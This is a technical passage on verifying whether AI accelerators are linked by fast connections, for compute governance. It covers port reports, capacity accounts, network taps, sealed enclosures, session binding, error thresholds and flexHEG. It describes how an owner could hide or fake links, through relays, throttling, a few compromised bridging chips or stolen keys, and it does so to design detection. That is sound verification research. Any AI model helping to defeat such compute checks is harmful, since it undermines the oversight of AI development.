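Within such a rack, wiring evidence, unlike performance evidence, can support the claim that only the declared cables and switches sit between the chips. This matters to a customer worried about interception or an inspector checking that the rack is as the manufacturer built it. Between racks, the performance definition is more practical, because someone can hide a relay in a few metres of slack and a mirror can replace the cable.

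Sealing a rack is complicated, however. NVIDIA designed the NVL72's switch trays so that technicians can replace them while the rack is running, and each replacement would break the seal. Racks meant for larger systems also need openings for optical fibre, so an inspector would have to count the fibres leaving the rack and establish where each one goes.

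## Checking for an undisclosed fast link between known chips

An owner under a limit on cluster size may declare that two known accelerators, A and B, have no fast connection. Latency and bandwidth tests are much less useful for checking this maximum-bandwidth claim than for proving that a link exists, so the verifier has to rely mainly on reports from the chips, an account of every data path out of them, and inspection of the wiring.

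### Why a slow answer proves nothing

The verifier can prove that A and B have a fast connection by finding one fast path. To prove that they have none, it has to rule out every path, including any that the owner could restore after the test.

The owner can easily make a fast link look slow. In the earlier latency budget, a direct link had a round trip of 174 ns. Adding 2,000 ns of delay raises that to 2,174 ns, the same as for two GPUs in one rack that communicate through network cards. The owner can also throttle a 900 GB/s link to 50 GB/s to look like 400 Gb/s Ethernet, or unplug the cable until the test is over.

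O'Gara and colleagues discuss a similar problem with checking a chip's location. A slow reply only makes the location less certain, so a regulator could assume the chip is in a forbidden place whenever the measurements don't rule that out. The equivalent rule for links would treat A and B as connected until the owner shows otherwise. Owners would then gain nothing by answering slowly, but honest owners would need some other way to show that their chips aren't connected.

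Timing can help a verifier indirectly, by showing that two chips are far apart. Suppose the verifier has trusted timing devices at two places a distance *D* apart. If response times show that chip A is within *r*_A of the first device and chip B is within *r*_B of the second, the chips are at least *D* − *r*_A − *r*_B apart. With devices 1,000 m apart and both bounds at 50 m, the chips are at least 900 m apart and a round trip between them takes at least 6,000 ns, so they can't share a rack or a copper cable. But an optical link could still join them at full bandwidth, and the argument fails if the owner has copied either chip's key into a box near a timing device.

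### What honest chips can report

If both chips are honest, the simplest evidence is a signed list of all their ports. For each port, the list would include the authenticated partner or show that the port is off. It would also include the total data sent and the number of times the link has trained, because a port that is off now may have been on earlier. The verifier would compare the list with the manufacturer's design. For a Rubin GPU, the list should have 36 NVLink entries plus the connections to the host.

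One honest chip is enough to expose a direct cable between chips A and B. If A is honest, its list includes B even if B's list omits A. A compromised B could stay off A's list by authenticating as a third chip whose key the owner has stolen.

Chips can also be restricted to communicating with approved partners. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting all traffic that leaves an accelerator and supplying keys only for permitted connections, so an unapproved chip couldn't read what it received. For chips without the hardware to do this, they suggest occasional authentication challenges at random times, which they expect to be less secure. Traffic between challenges would be unprotected, so an owner who could switch connections quickly might connect the approved partner only when a challenge arrived.

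The verifier needs lists from the other chips too, because A and B may each have a permitted link to accelerator C, which can forward data between them. The verifier has to search the lists for any chain of links from A to B.

### A capacity account for one GPU

The verifier can check the list by loading every declared port at once with unpredictable data. A port sending its full rated traffic to its declared partner has no capacity left for a hidden link at that moment.

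Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* notes that an NVIDIA B200 in an eight-GPU server has NVLink ports that carry 900 GB/s each way and a fifth-generation PCIe port. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* gives about 64 GB/s for such a PCIe port with 16 lanes and about 50 GB/s for a 400 Gb/s Ethernet connection. Data from the network card normally reaches the GPU through the GPU's PCIe port, so adding the card's 50 GB/s would count the same capacity twice. The account below assumes that each port reaches 95 per cent of its rated speed.

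| Exit from the GPU | Rated, each way | Carried in the test | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink ports | 900 GB/s | 855 GB/s | 45 GB/s |
| PCIe port, including traffic to the network card | 64 GB/s | 61 GB/s | 3 GB/s |
| Total | 964 GB/s | 916 GB/s | 48 GB/s |

Packet headers and pauses probably explain most of the 48 GB/s, but the verifier can't distinguish them from diverted data. That 48 GB/s is nearly the network card's entire capacity. If one copy of the 671-billion-parameter model from the earlier example ran on 72 such GPUs, their unexplained bandwidth would total about 3,500 GB/s, enough to send the copy's 1.34 TB of gradients in 0.4 seconds. A link that reached only 510 GB/s, like the Blackwell link in *The Serialized Bridge*, would leave 390 GB/s unexplained on NVLink alone.

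The account can therefore rule out a second connection as fast as NVLink, but not a slower one that would still be useful for training. Confirming the 1 MB/s limit that Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose would require measuring NVLink traffic to within about one part in a million.

The account also omits any exit that isn't on the manufacturer's list. This could matter for a GPU with NVLink-C2C, which has a much faster route to its host than PCIe. The account doesn't cover what happens after the test either, when the owner can move a cable or have a declared partner forward data. Frequent testing would help only if the owner couldn't change the connections between tests.

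### Traffic through the host

A chip that rejects NVLink connections from unknown partners still has to communicate with its host, which can pass data from chip A to chip B, through B's host if the chips are in different servers. Encrypting the GPU's traffic doesn't prevent this, because the host is allowed to receive that traffic and has its own key.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest adding PCIe latency as a deterrent, which would slow some ways of dividing the work much more than others. Suppose it adds 100 microseconds to each exchange, and a training step normally takes ten seconds. Tensor parallelism might need 40,000 exchanges per step, which would add four seconds if none of the delay overlapped with computation. Data parallelism needs about one exchange per step, so each step would take only 0.1 milliseconds longer.

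Extra latency doesn't necessarily reduce bandwidth. The data rate is the amount of data in transit divided by the round-trip time, so a 64 GB/s connection with a 100-microsecond round trip needs 6.4 MB in transit to stay full. If the port allowed only 64 kB in transit, the rate would fall to 0.64 GB/s. Adding such a limit would therefore reduce bandwidth more than the delay alone, but it would also slow down model loading. The delay itself would affect honest users too, because the host's instructions to the GPU would arrive late.

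An honest GPU could instead sign a count of its PCIe traffic. This wouldn't slow anything down, and a steady flow of many gigabytes per second would be hard to explain as ordinary inference. But the count wouldn't show where the host sent the data.

### A few compromised devices as a bridge

The owner can also use the bridge that O'Gara and colleagues describe, in which a few compromised devices carry averaged gradients between two supposedly separate groups. Every other chip can remain uncompromised and report its partners correctly, so cheating is much easier than if the owner had to compromise every chip.

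The bridge doesn't need NVLink speeds. One device with a 50 GB/s connection could send 1.34 TB in 27 seconds, and ten together could send it in under three seconds. Adding latency to PCIe would barely affect the devices, since they exchange data only once per step.

Random inspections are unlikely to find so few devices. If ten out of 2,000 accelerators are compromised and an inspector examines 100 at random, the chance of picking at least one is about 40 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take more than 500 inspections, even if the inspector never missed a compromised chip. Opening a chip to examine it may also destroy it.

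O'Gara and colleagues mainly propose layering several defences against tampering, so that an attacker has to defeat all of them. They also suggest varying the chip designs, so that a successful attack on one design would affect only a fraction of the chips. However, multiple designs would cost more to develop and test, and an attacker might need to defeat only the weakest one to build a bridge.

### Inspection and sealed enclosures

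A compromised chip can sign a false list of the chips it is linked to, but it still needs a physical path for the data. If inspectors can account for everything that enters and leaves a rack, they can put an upper limit on its outside bandwidth without trusting any of the chips inside. For example, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs with only eight 400 Gb/s network ports can send at most 400 GB/s to the outside, or 5.6 GB/s per GPU on average.

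The seal has to reveal or prevent later changes. O'Gara and colleagues describe several ways to do this:

- A fine electrical mesh around the hardware detects cuts and holes.
- A radio transmitter inside the enclosure measures how the waves reflect, and an opening changes the pattern.
- The enclosure's own manufacturing variations supply a cryptographic key, which the hardware can't reconstruct after someone damages the enclosure.

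The first two need power, so a battery has to keep them running during shipping and outages. The third can protect the key without one. After detecting a breach, the system could erase the keys that the GPU needs to start, or destroy the chip.

Most research on such protection concerns smartcards and other low-power devices, and researchers haven't tested it extensively on AI chips. An accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure has to release heat while still blocking physical access. Sealing the enclosure also makes repairs harder. False alarms would be a problem at scale. If each enclosure had one every 50 years on average, a site with 10,000 enclosures would have about four a week, and each might interrupt a training run.

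An enclosure can rule out a fast link without blocking every possible signal. Cankaya cites laboratory experiments in which a computer's memory leaked about 1,000 bits per second by radio over 3 m. At that rate, sending 1.34 TB would take about 340 years. A purpose-built radio or laser transmitter could be far faster, so inspectors still have to look for added equipment.

### Taps and guarded wiring

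Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that needs no chip trusted by both sides. The draft treats the other side's processors as untrustworthy even after inspection, because researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon without altering its visible layout. Both sides would need to inspect only simpler parts, such as cables and optical splitters, which copy light from one fibre into another.

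The system uses network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable. It works roughly as follows:

1. The accelerators sit inside a guarded perimeter, and every data cable that crosses it passes through a tap.
2. The tap computes hashes of the traffic and sends only those hashes to the verifier.
3. A splitter gives the owner a copy of the tap's output. The owner recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap hasn't leaked anything else.
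4. The verifier later picks hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to an isolated facility on site, which checks it by repeating the declared computation.

If A and B are in different perimeters, a hidden cable between them has to cross both boundaries. Ruling one out therefore depends heavily on guards and inspectors, who have to establish that the tapped cables are the only ones. Cankaya proposes continuous monitoring of the outer boundary, the taps' cabling, radio emissions, and everyone who enters. If A and B are in the same perimeter, taps at its edge can't detect a link between them.

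*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. An earlier version, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), contains a schematic design and a feasibility assessment.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar arrangement, but measures how well a permitted computation can predict the cluster's output. The owner could use the capacity taken up by the less predictable part to smuggle out other results. This test is stricter than the capacity account for a GPU because it can expose data hidden in declared traffic.

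Cankaya estimates that the materials for tapping the outside connections of a 200,000-GPU data centre would cost $885,000, about 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost, even with a hundred times the expected traffic. The estimate excludes the physical security needed to stop the owner from running a cable around the taps, which matters most for a hidden link.

### Whether taps can reach scale-up links

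Tapping the networks inside a data centre is harder because they carry far more data. For the optical links between groups of 256 GPUs, Cankaya suggests putting a splitter on every fibre and using an optical switch to choose one fibre at random. Recording 0.01 per cent of the traffic would cost about $25,000 per group, or 0.2 per cent of the group's price.

Copper has no equivalent of an optical splitter, so these taps can't monitor NVLink inside a rack. Cankaya describes two alternatives, both needing a manufacturer's cooperation and at least a year of preparation. The switch chips could copy some of the data they handle to a monitoring port without delaying the original. Or a modified retimer on the cable could copy the data, but current retimers add about 60 ns of delay in each direction. That is as much as 12 m of extra copper cable would add, so a timing test would have to allow for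 it.

Google's TPU pods have optical links, but these are also difficult to tap. Light travels both ways in each fibre, and the optical switches already use up much of the signal strength that a splitter would need. A pod can contain more than 9,000 accelerators, so a large training run could take place inside one pod without sending its gradients through a tap at the pod's edge.

The closest working prototype handles Ethernet. Amodo tested the hashing part of a tap at 400 Gb/s, using artificial traffic from a second machine. A server with a 32-core processor kept up when frames (Ethernet's units of data) were 1,500 bytes or longer, but not when they were 64 bytes, the smallest size. The hashing hardware in NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network processor levelled off at about 162 Gb/s. Amodo has not yet built a version with reconfigurable chips, which could take up less space than putting a server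 on every link.

The successful result with 1,500-byte frames used keyed hashes, which are secure only while the key is secret. This conflicts with Cankaya's design, in which the owner needs the key to recompute the hashes. BLAKE3, the unkeyed hash that Amodo tested, kept up only when frames were 9,000 bytes. Storing one 16-byte hash for each 1,500-byte frame would also take about 44 TB a day on a single busy link.

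A B200's NVLink ports send 7.2 Tb/s, 18 times the prototype's rate. Recording all the outgoing NVLink traffic from 72 such GPUs would therefore take 1,296 of Amodo's servers, even if someone found a way to tap the copper.

Optical links between racks, which NVIDIA plans for NVL576, may be easier to reach. But a splitter has to leave most of the light for the genuine receiver, so its copy of the signal is weak, and Cankaya expects that copy to need amplification at 112 billion symbols per second. Amodo is investigating whether splitting works at these speeds under realistic conditions.

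## Combining the tests into one procedure

Each of the earlier tests misses some fakes. Authentication doesn't detect a relay, a full-speed relay passes a bandwidth challenge, and a timing test may miss a fast relay box on a short cable. Running all the tests catches many of these fakes, but only if the same chips respond to every test.

The procedure below covers only the claim that GPUs A and B, in a 72-GPU rack like NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, belong to the same scale-up domain, with one layer of switches between them. It is a design, and some steps need circuits that current GPUs are not known to have.

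### The steps

1. The owner states the claim. It names A, B, the 36 switches and the port at each end of every cable. It also promises that A and B can exchange at least 900 GB/s each way, with nothing on the path except those cables and switches.
2. An inspector enrols the hardware, first checking for extra equipment and then recording each device's permanent identity, each cable's fingerprint and its shortest round-trip time.
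3. The verifier sends a fresh nonce. A, B and the switches authenticate one another, and A and B agree on a session key.
4. Each GPU and each switch time the cable between them in both directions, which covers 72 cables.
5. A sends B 90 GB of unpredictable data through all the switches, and B returns the digest before a deadline. They then swap roles. The other GPUs in the rack run the same test in pairs at the same time, so the owner can't lend one fast connection to each pair in turn.
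6. Each port measures its cable and compares the result with the enrolled fingerprint.
7. A and B each sign a record of the claim, the nonce and all the results. The verifier checks that the two records agree.
8. The verifier repeats steps 3 to 7 at random times.

The inspector should record a permanent identity in step 2 because attestation keys change. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) uses the processor's unique chip ID in certificates that show which organisation manages a server, because certificates tied to the attestation key would need replacing after every security update.

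Random timing matters because an owner could remove a relay before a scheduled test. If tests come once an hour on average, at unpredictable moments, an owner who inserts a relay for two hours has about a 14 per cent chance of avoiding them all. For six hours, the chance is about one in 400.

### Why the tests must share a session

Suppose the owner has moved B to another building and left a third GPU, C, in the rack. If each test has its own session, B can authenticate through a relay while C answers the timing test and the bandwidth challenge. A's cables haven't changed, so their fingerprints still match. Every result is accurate, but only the authentication result is about B.

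A similar flaw affected several login protocols proposed for the internet. *Man-in-the-Middle in Tunnelled Authentication* (Asokan, Niemi and Nyberg, 2002) examines designs in which a user's device opens an encrypted tunnel to a server, then logs in through it with an older protocol. Only the server proves its identity when the tunnel opens, so an attacker can open one, wait for a genuine user to start logging in elsewhere without a tunnel, and forward that user's messages through the attacker's tunnel. The server accepts the login, and the attacker can compute the keys for the rest of the session because they are derived only from the tunnel's keys.

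One of the older protocols was well designed and produced strong keys of its own, so the weakness came from combining the protocols. Asokan and colleagues proposed deriving the final keys from both protocols, so that only someone who completed both could compute them.

Putting several test results in one certificate doesn't prove that they came from the same GPU. Alpay and Alpay combine a GPU's latency map with evidence of its location, and argue that this defeats a relay because a proxy at the claimed site couldn't reproduce the map. But a program on the GPU produces the map, while the host's network connection answers the internet probes used to estimate location. An owner could let a proxy at the claimed site answer the probes and submit a map from a GPU elsewhere. Hashing the two results together wouldn't prevent this, because the hash would show only that someone had put them in the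 same certificate.

A shared nonce isn't enough either, because the owner can give it to any number of devices. *Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional* (2025) describes Gavin Lowe's 1995 attack on the Needham–Schroeder protocol, which worked because nothing tied a nonce to the party that had chosen it. The tests also need a secret that only A and B have.

### Binding the messages together

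A and B first compute a session hash, *s*, from the verifier's nonce, their own identities, the list of switches and ports, and the public values from their key exchange. From the session key *K*, they derive a separate key for each test and port:

*k* = *F*(*K*, *s*, test name, port number)

Here *F* is a pseudorandom function. Every untimed message between A and B contains the test name, the port number, *s* and an authentication tag computed with *k*. The bandwidth digest also uses such a key. When a transfer uses all 36 ports, each port computes its own digest.

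C can't answer for B because it doesn't have *K*. A recording from an earlier session has the wrong nonce, and an answer from another port or another test has a tag made with the wrong key. As in the signed report, the port number has to come from the hardware, not the driver.

A 64-bit timed reply has no room for *s* and the port number, so the replying device includes them in the hash it sends beforehand, along with its identity and secret, and covers them again in its signature afterwards. Switches can do this without holding *K*, so a compromised switch can't compute the bandwidth digest in B's place.

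A cable can't use a key, so fingerprints have to be bound differently. The port that holds the session has to take the measurement itself. It also has to report its link-training count at the start and end to show that nobody unplugged the cable between the tests.

Two recent designs for trusted execution environments, which isolate programs from the rest of a computer, use similar methods, though neither concerns links between accelerators. In *PRA-TLS* (2026), one protected program encrypts the verifier's nonce with a key specific to its machine, and another has to decrypt it. If an attacker has relayed the request to a different machine, the keys differ and decryption fails. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) puts a hash of the server's key-exchange value into the attestation evidence, so evidence from one connection is useless in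 another.

Binding doesn't detect a relay that forwards the whole session unchanged. The timing test and the fingerprint still have to do that.

### Setting thresholds

A test can pass a fake link (false acceptance) or fail a genuine one (false rejection). Loosening a limit reduces false rejections but lets more fakes through. A cloud customer might tolerate some false acceptances to avoid constant disputes, while a treaty inspector might prefer to investigate more false rejections than miss a fake link.

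To set the limits, the verifier should run the tests on many links that inspectors have confirmed are genuine. If 3,000 independent sessions produce no failures, the verifier can be about 95 per cent confident that the false rejection rate is below 0.1 per cent. The sample should include different racks, temperatures, firmware versions and workloads, because 3,000 sessions on one cable would mostly show how that cable behaves.

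Alpay and Alpay show how useful it is to measure noise first. The 30-cycle jump they found inside a B200 is 342 times the typical variation in their six-hour run, so it's very unlikely to be noise. They measured that variation on an RTX 5090, a different product. The mismatch hardly matters with such a large margin, but a verifier looking for a 10 ns delay should calibrate on the GPU model being tested.

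They also treat missing processing blocks or a steady drift in the readings as signs of a failed measurement. An adjacency test could similarly have a third outcome, "invalid", for incomplete data. The verifier would need to limit how many invalid results it accepts, or a cheating owner could produce them indefinitely.

The timing test keeps the shortest result, so a single impossibly short reading can distort it. When Alpay and Alpay used 169 internet probes to locate the B200, one supposedly distant probe reported a reply faster than light could have travelled. They attributed this to a wrong location in the probe's registration and discarded it. A link test should likewise discard any time too short for the enrolled cable, since it indicates a fault or deception.

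Calibrating the tests on genuine links can't tell us their false acceptance rate. To estimate it, someone has to build relays and try to beat the tests, and the estimate applies only to relays no better than the ones they built.

### An example with assumed rates

The rates below are invented to show the arithmetic. The last column is for one attack, a fast relay box on a cable of the original length.

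| Test | Genuine link fails | Relay passes |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | 0.01% | 100% |
| Timing | 0.1% | 20% |
| Bandwidth | 1% | 100% |
| Fingerprint | 0.5% | 1% |

If the errors are independent, a genuine link passes all four tests with probability 0.9999 × 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.995, or about 98.4 per cent, so the false rejection rate is about 1.6 per cent. With 36 pairs tested every hour, the rack would have about 14 false alarms a day.

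Retrying helps a lot if the failures are independent. If the verifier rejects a link only after three failures in a row, the false-alarm rate falls to about four in a million, or one false alarm every nine months. But a link that fails because it is busy or hot will probably still be so a second later. If each retry has a 50 per cent chance of failing too, the rack has three or four false alarms a day. The verifier should therefore pause other traffic or wait before retrying.

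The relay passes all four tests with probability 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2 per cent, again assuming independence. The authentication and bandwidth tests do not lower this probability because this relay always passes them, however strong the cryptography is.

The timing and fingerprint errors may well be correlated. Heat affects both the cable and the electronics, and retraining a link can change both its buffer delay and its filter settings. If the relay passes the fingerprint test only in sessions where it also passes the timing test, it passes both 1 per cent of the time, five times the estimate that assumes independence. An owner might also be able to control when this happens, for example by warming the rack.

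Compromised chips cause the strongest correlation, because a single stolen key can defeat every test at once. If one cheating owner in a hundred has copied B's key, the procedure will accept at least one cheat in a hundred, even if it catches all the others.

A failed session is weak evidence of fraud if fraud is rare. Suppose one session in 1,000 involves the relay, and the tests catch it 99 per cent of the time. In 100,000 sessions, they would catch 99 relays and reject about 1,600 genuine links, so only 6 per cent of the failures would be fraud. It is therefore sensible to respond to a failure with another test, and then an inspection.

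### Reading a failed test

The table shows what each fault or attack should do to the measurements of one GPU's link to the switches. It is based on the delays used earlier (5 ns in each direction for a relay box and 60 ns for a retimer) and hasn't been checked against NVLink measurements.

| Cause | Shortest round trip | Bandwidth | Fingerprint | Training count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded lane | about the same | lower by a steady amount, at most 2.8% if it disables one of 36 links | may change on that wire | usually rises |
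| Congestion | same, if any message avoids the queue | lower, and varies | same | same |
| Replaced cable | 1 ns more per extra 10 cm | same | changes along the whole cable | rises |
| Added retimer | 120 ns more | same | changes from the retimer onwards | rises |
| One full-speed relay box, original length | 10 ns more | same | changes from the box onwards | rises |
| Two full-speed relay boxes, 498 m of extra fibre | 5,000 ns more | same | changes from the first box onwards | rises |

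A retimer and a relay box are the hardest to tell apart, because both regenerate the signal. The only clear difference in the table is that the relay has a smaller delay, so a slow relay could pass as a retimer. If the owner hasn't declared a retimer, the verifier should treat either one as a violation until an inspector has looked at it.

A relay installed during a repair can look like a new cable. It adds 10 ns of delay, the same as an extra metre of copper, and the owner can attribute the changed fingerprint to the repair. An inspector can tell whether the cable explains the delay by measuring its length.

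Congestion and deliberate throttling look the same in a bandwidth test. Congestion should disappear when other traffic stops, but a degraded lane should still be slow.

If all the links in the rack have slowed slightly and their fingerprints have drifted, the likely cause is temperature or a firmware update. If only one link has changed, the inspector can start by checking that cable.

### Where the checks could run

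The same procedure gives different assurances depending on which component takes the measurements.

| Location | What it could measure | Whom the verifier must trust | Present hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| User software | bandwidth, coarse timing, reported layout | the owner's host and driver, plus the GPU maker | works now |
| GPU firmware | port counters, training records, filter settings | the GPU maker | probably possible with an update for some measurements |
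| Link controller | precise timing, full-speed digest, reflections | the GPU and switch makers | mostly needs new silicon |
| Separate security processor | all data that passes through it | makers of the processor and its enclosure | needs new hardware for NVLink |

User software is the easiest place to start, but it often relies on what the driver reports. *Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) describes a scheduler that reads the NVLink layout with NVIDIA's standard command-line tool. The scheduler calculates each connection's bandwidth from its type and number of links instead of measuring it. This works for scheduling jobs, but an owner could alter the tool's output.

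Running the software in a TEE makes tampering harder. However, as Sakurai explains, two attacks disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, extract secrets from TEEs using a device inserted between a server's memory modules and their slots. On some Intel processors, the attacker can obtain the attestation key and forge reports. These attacks require physical access to the server, which the owner of a data centre has.

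Firmware has better access to the GPU. NVIDIA's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose processors, some of which serve as a system processor with access to the whole chip (Petrie and Aarne, 2025, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). A firmware update could probably make these processors sign link-training counts and port records. NVIDIA would have to write or approve the update, because its chips run only firmware it has signed. An attacker can defeat the signature check by disturbing the voltage during the check if the chip isn't protected against this. Firmware also can't timestamp a signal at the pins if the port has no circuit for it.

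The link controller, the circuit that runs the port, is the best place to do the timing and fingerprinting, but changing it takes years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding new hardware to all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. Older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started at the end of 2026, the change would be complete between about 2030 and 2034. A verifier that only needs to check new racks could benefit sooner.

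### A separate processor and flexHEG

With all three of these locations, the verifier must trust the accelerator's manufacturer. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the flexHEG proposal, which is meant to reduce that dependence. A tamper-proof enclosure would contain one or more AI chips and a guarantee processor, which sits between the chips and everything outside. The design would ideally be open source. If someone tampered with the enclosure, it would erase the keys used to sign claims.

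In an earlier report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) preferred a separate chip because outsiders could audit it more easily than a processor inside a proprietary accelerator. They acknowledged the major drawback that someone could divert accelerators before the chip is attached, or remove the chip later.

An adjacency proof would have the same binding problem described earlier. The timing test would measure the distance to B's guarantee processor, so an owner who separated the processor from B's GPU could leave the processor in the rack and move the GPU. Either the enclosure has to prevent this, or the GPU has to be unable to work without its own processor.

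Petrie and Aarne also describe how guarantee processors could form an encrypted cluster. The owner declares which chips need to communicate, and each processor looks up its partners' public keys in a local table or by requesting approval from an outside authority. Each processor then creates a random key for the data it sends and gives that key to every approved recipient. Because the processors control the keys, they have a reliable list of which chips can read one another's data.

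That list doesn't show how far apart the chips are, because a relay could forward the encrypted traffic. The shared sending key is also a problem for the bandwidth challenge, because any of A's recipients could use it to compute the digest in B's place. Sharing the key makes it efficient to send the same data to many chips, but an adjacency test needs a separate key for each pair.

For existing systems, Petrie and Aarne favour putting the guarantee processor in the network card, which other companies could modify or replace. The card sits on the scale-out network, so the NVLink traffic between A and B never reaches it. A network card handles up to 800 Gb/s, and a device guarding a Rubin GPU's NVLink in the same way would have to carry 18 times as much at the launch speed of 1,800 GB/s each way, or 15 times as much at the 1,500 GB/s that NVIDIA now lists. The alternative is to put guarantee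 processors in the NVLink switches.

Another option is to seal the whole rack, including its cables, in one enclosure. An intact seal would then provide much of the evidence that otherwise comes from the timing and fingerprint tests. Petrie and Aarne note that a larger enclosure is more likely to need opening for repairs. They suggest including spare accelerators, which is easier in a rack with central switches, like the NVL72, than in a grid like Google's.

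Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. In July 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* still described hardware for enforcing rules on AI chips as largely policy proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates bandwidth limits built into chips as speculative but considers limits imposed by equipment outside the chips achievable in the near term. Proving adjacency requires less than enforcement does, because the hardware only has to report a connection, not block it. A tamper-evident enclosure that inspectors check afterwards might therefore be enough.
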